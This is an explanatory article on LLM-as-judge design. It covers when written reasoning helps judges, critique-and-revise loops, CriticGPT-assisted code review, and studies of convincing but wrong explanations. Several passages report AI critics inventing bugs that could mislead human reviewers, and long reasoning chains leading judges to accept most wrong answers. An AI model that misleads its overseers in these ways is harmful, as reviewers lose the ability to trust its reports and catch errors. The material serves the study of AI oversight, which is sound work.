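Written reasons can also make it harder to tell a response from a slightly worse one, because they concentrate the judge's probabilities on one score.

Victor Wang and colleagues measured how much this effect reduces accuracy. They used weighted scores to pick the better of two responses, and their four judges were more accurate without written reasons in 30 of 40 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B scored the RewardBench responses one at a time, it picked the right one 79.3% of the time without reasons and 72.7% with them. For GPT-4o the difference was small (88.0% without reasons and 87.4% with them).

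Reasons helped more when the judge chose directly between two responses. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% with reasons and 68.6% without. Comparing two texts at once is harder for a small model, and working through the comparison apparently helped more than the loss of detail in the probabilities hurt. GPT-4o still did slightly better on RewardBench without reasons.

### Which tasks benefit from reasoning?

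The models in those studies wrote a short explanation when the prompt asked for one. Newer models can write out long reasoning before they reply, and users can switch this on or off in some of them. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues compared the two settings in three small Qwen 3 models in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025). The table gives the accuracy of the largest, with 4 billion parameters, on the four parts of RewardBench. The last column shows how much computing the judge needed with reasoning on, relative to the plain prompt with reasoning off.

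| Part of RewardBench | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning off, with a rubric | Computing with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% | 1.5 times |
| Chat Hard (subtle differences) | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% | 1.5 times |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% | 2.5 times |

On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computing. Without reasoning, putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times the computing, because the judge had to read all the examples every time. Reasoning also raised the judge's consistency from 74% to 83% when another model padded the worse response with extra words.

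Safety was the exception, where a rubric helped the 4-billion-parameter model more than reasoning did. The gap was wider for the 1.7-billion-parameter model (84.5% with a rubric, 71.7% with reasoning). The safety rubrics stated what counts as a proper refusal and when refusing is a mistake, which a judge can't work out by thinking longer. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on Safety and Chat Hard with or without reasoning, which is worse than guessing.

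Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made the same comparison on three benchmarks. Their judges included Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning again brought the largest gains for the money in mathematics and coding, but it helped little on safety and factual knowledge and sometimes made the verdicts worse. From individual cases, they concluded that reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something, such as the steps of a proof. They also concluded that it is wasted when the better response is obvious and can do harm when the judge weighs irrelevant considerations.

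Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a program, called a router, to decide for each pair of responses whether the judge should reason. If π is the router's rule and *C* is the budget, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{verdict is correct}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le C$$

where 𝔼 means the average over all pairs. A router trained mostly on mathematics might overspend or choose badly when users start to send other questions. To guard against this, the researchers trained it to do well on the least favourable mix of questions within a set distance of the training mix.

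#### When the judge already has the answer

*SLMJury* tested 13 small models as judges of solutions to mathematics problems, and 8 of them did better with a verdict of at most ten tokens than with room for thousands of tokens of reasoning. This seems to contradict the findings of the other two studies, but the judges in *SLMJury* were given the correct answer and mostly had to check whether two numbers matched. In the other two studies, the judges had to find the error themselves.

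Having a reference answer can't be the whole explanation, because the same judges also had the correct answers to common-sense questions, and 8 of the 13 did better on those with reasoning. One small judge's accuracy rose from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

With the newest models, the amount of reasoning may matter less. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent reasoning models check answers to 600 very difficult exam questions, with either low or medium reasoning effort. Accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The judges could see the correct answers, and both settings involved some reasoning, so the result doesn't mean that reasoning is useless.

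The labels also call for caution, because for 553 of the 600 items Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the verdict shared by at least 90% of their own judge set-ups as the truth. This guarantees high accuracy for almost any judge. The other 47 items, which they resolved by hand, are more informative. Changing the effort altered 13.5% of the verdicts on these items but moved accuracy by only 0.3 points, so it corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong.

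The evidence favours having a judge reason when it must check mathematics, code or a subtle comparison without a reference answer. Reasoning is probably not worth the cost when the judge only has to match an answer to a reference, and it may make fine-grained scores worse. For safety rules, a better rubric is likely to help more than reasoning. The effect also depends on the judge's strength. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, removing the written reasons made weaker judges much less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

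### Sending the criticism back to the writer

A judge's feedback can also improve the response. A program puts the original request, the response and the judge's criticism into a new prompt, and the writing model generates a revised version. The judge can then assess the revision, and the cycle can repeat until the feedback contains no serious criticism or the developer's budget runs out.

At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to do every part of this cycle. One of their examples runs as follows:

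1. The request is to summarise the setting of a short story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. The story's last words reveal that he is Steve, the main character of the video game Minecraft.
2. The model answers that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and describes the king and the narrator.
3. The critique points out that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.
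4. The revised answer places the kingdom in Minecraft and leaves the rest as it was.

A writer who gets only a score of 3 out of 5 knows that something is missing, but not what. An explanation can identify the error. In an arithmetic example, the model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be a 4, which is enough to correct the answer without redoing the sum.

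Critiques vary in quality, so it helps to generate several and keep the best. The same model can rate them. Asked whether a critique is valid and helpful, it assigns probabilities to "Yes" and "No", which give a score of

$$\text{helpfulness} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Saunders and colleagues compared revisions based on selected critiques with revisions that the model made without any critique. Both kinds improved the larger models' answers, but revisions with critiques improved them more. Small models didn't improve their answers either way. Since the model got a second attempt in both cases, the extra gain must come from the critiques or from selecting them. The comparison doesn't show whether specific criticism helps more than a score alone, because the model wasn't given a score in either case.

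The cycle can also damage a good answer. The OpenAI models always produced a critique on request, even of a perfect answer, so the researchers had the model estimate separately whether the answer had any flaw worth criticising. Without that step, the writer may "correct" things that were right. *SLMJury* reports a related failure. Three small judges criticised one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds, and accuracy fell in every configuration tested.

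A judge may also detect a fault that it fails to describe. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between recognizing a flawed answer and describing the flaw. A low score with a weak explanation may therefore still be right, which is a reason to keep the score as well as the feedback.

### Do critiques help people find errors?

Saunders and colleagues also gave the model's critiques to people who were checking summaries. With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws. In summaries that were deliberately misleading, they found the planted flaw about 50% more often than people without help.

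Most of the flaws that the assisted group reported came straight from the model's critiques, and these were about as many as unassisted people found in total. So if an unassisted person found 10 flaws, an assisted person would report about 15, of which 10 came from the model and only 5 they found themselves. Some drop in the flaws people find themselves is expected, since the model has already named some that they would have found anyway. But people may also search less hard once they have a list, which would make a flaw missing from the list more likely to escape everyone.

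In OpenAI's next study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used the ratings to train a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques that people would rate highly.

The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the reviewers wrote shorter critiques, and also because they didn't know some programming libraries well. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the model's critique to the human one in 63% of cases.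 CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated as flawless.

The drawback was false alarms. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

Here *r* is the predicted human rating, *n* is the number of passages the critique marks as faulty, and λ is a setting the researchers choose. A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms.

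Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than reviewers without help. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted comments and seldom added any, so their main contribution was to filter CriticGPT's output.

Filtering works when a claim is easier to check than to discover. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only in the folder "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT warned that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer needs some experience to notice this flaw but can confirm it in a moment, because "/safedir-private/notes.txt" begins with "/safedir". McAleese and colleagues caution that reviewers may struggle with critiques that make obscure claims, and that an invented bug could lead people into mistakes they would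 otherwise have avoided.

Both experiments used models that are now far behind the best, so the size of the benefit may be quite different today. Better critics should catch more errors, but the errors they invent may be harder to recognise.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A good explanation is not a reliable sign that the conclusion is right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people rated how comprehensive a model's reasoning was about cases before the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 pieces of reasoning, the ratings had a correlation of 0.08 with whether the model had correctly predicted the court's decision. With a sample this small, the true correlation could be from about −0.2 to 0.3, but even a correlation of 0.3 would make thorough reasoning a poor guide to correctness.

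Length and difficulty may add to an explanation's appeal. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports that people rated explanations of a system's recommendations higher when they were longer (a correlation of 0.46) and when they were harder to read (0.31). The longer explanations may have been more informative, so the higher ratings don't prove that people were mistaken. LLM judges showed both preferences more strongly, so they are unlikely to correct for them.

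These studies measured people's opinions of explanations, not the decisions they made after reading them. The clearest evidence of readers being misled comes from tests on models. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compares judges that saw answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without the reasoning behind them. In one set, only about 36% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 57% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 91% with it. The larger Qwen3-32B already accepted about 87% of the wrong answers without the reasoning, which left little room for an increase. People may be more sceptical than these small models, or they may have less time to check.

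A faithful explanation can be more useful for oversight than a convincing one, because it can expose a bad reason. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) highlighted the passages that led a small classifier to predict a human rights violation. The highlights did well on automatic tests of faithfulness but differed substantially from the reasons legal experts gave. The experts reviewed only ten cases. Still, a supervisor would want to know if a model relied on the wrong passages, which a fluent legal argument could have hidden.

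### True reasons that don't help

Arunkumar V, who described the family refused public housing for two independent reasons, worked out exactly when a true explanation fails the person who acts on it. Let each *R*ᵢ be a set of facts that is enough on its own for a refusal, and let *C* be the facts that the explanation cites and the applicant can change. Acting on the explanation can succeed only if

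$$C \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i$$

The explanation has to include at least one fact from every reason. The family's reasons were {assets} and {home ownership}, so citing only the assets is not enough.

Arunkumar V tested how well 20 models explained refusals under seven sets of rules, from food assistance to access to computer systems. When a request had several grounds for refusal, 37% of the explanations that stated at least one ground fully and correctly were still incomplete enough that an applicant who followed them would have been refused again. Telling three of the models to say exactly what the applicant should change made almost no difference. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the success rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 models with the most room to improve.

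Even these rates come from a lenient test, in which an explanation counts as successful if at least one change to the facts it cites would work. When Arunkumar V applied the advice exactly as 13 models had written it for the applicant, it succeeded in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

LLM judges could detect the problem, but only when asked the right question. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the reasons were correct. Arunkumar V measured how often a judge would rate an explanation that works above one that doesn't, where guessing would give 50%. The correctness ratings did so 56% to 62% of the time. When the judges were asked whether acting on the explanation would succeed, GPT-6 Luna reached 97% and Gemma-4-31B 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 67%. The study involved no human applicants, but it is easy to ask a judge whether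 acting on feedback would succeed before sending it to a writer.

### Using an explanation

It is safest to treat a judge's explanation as a list of claims to check, not as a record of how the judge reached its verdict. Some claims, such as that a summary isn't very engaging, are matters of taste and can't be checked against a source.

If a factual claim in the explanation turns out to be false, someone should recheck the score, though it may still be fair for other reasons. Either way, the reader should look for faults the judge didn't mention, ideally before reading its list.
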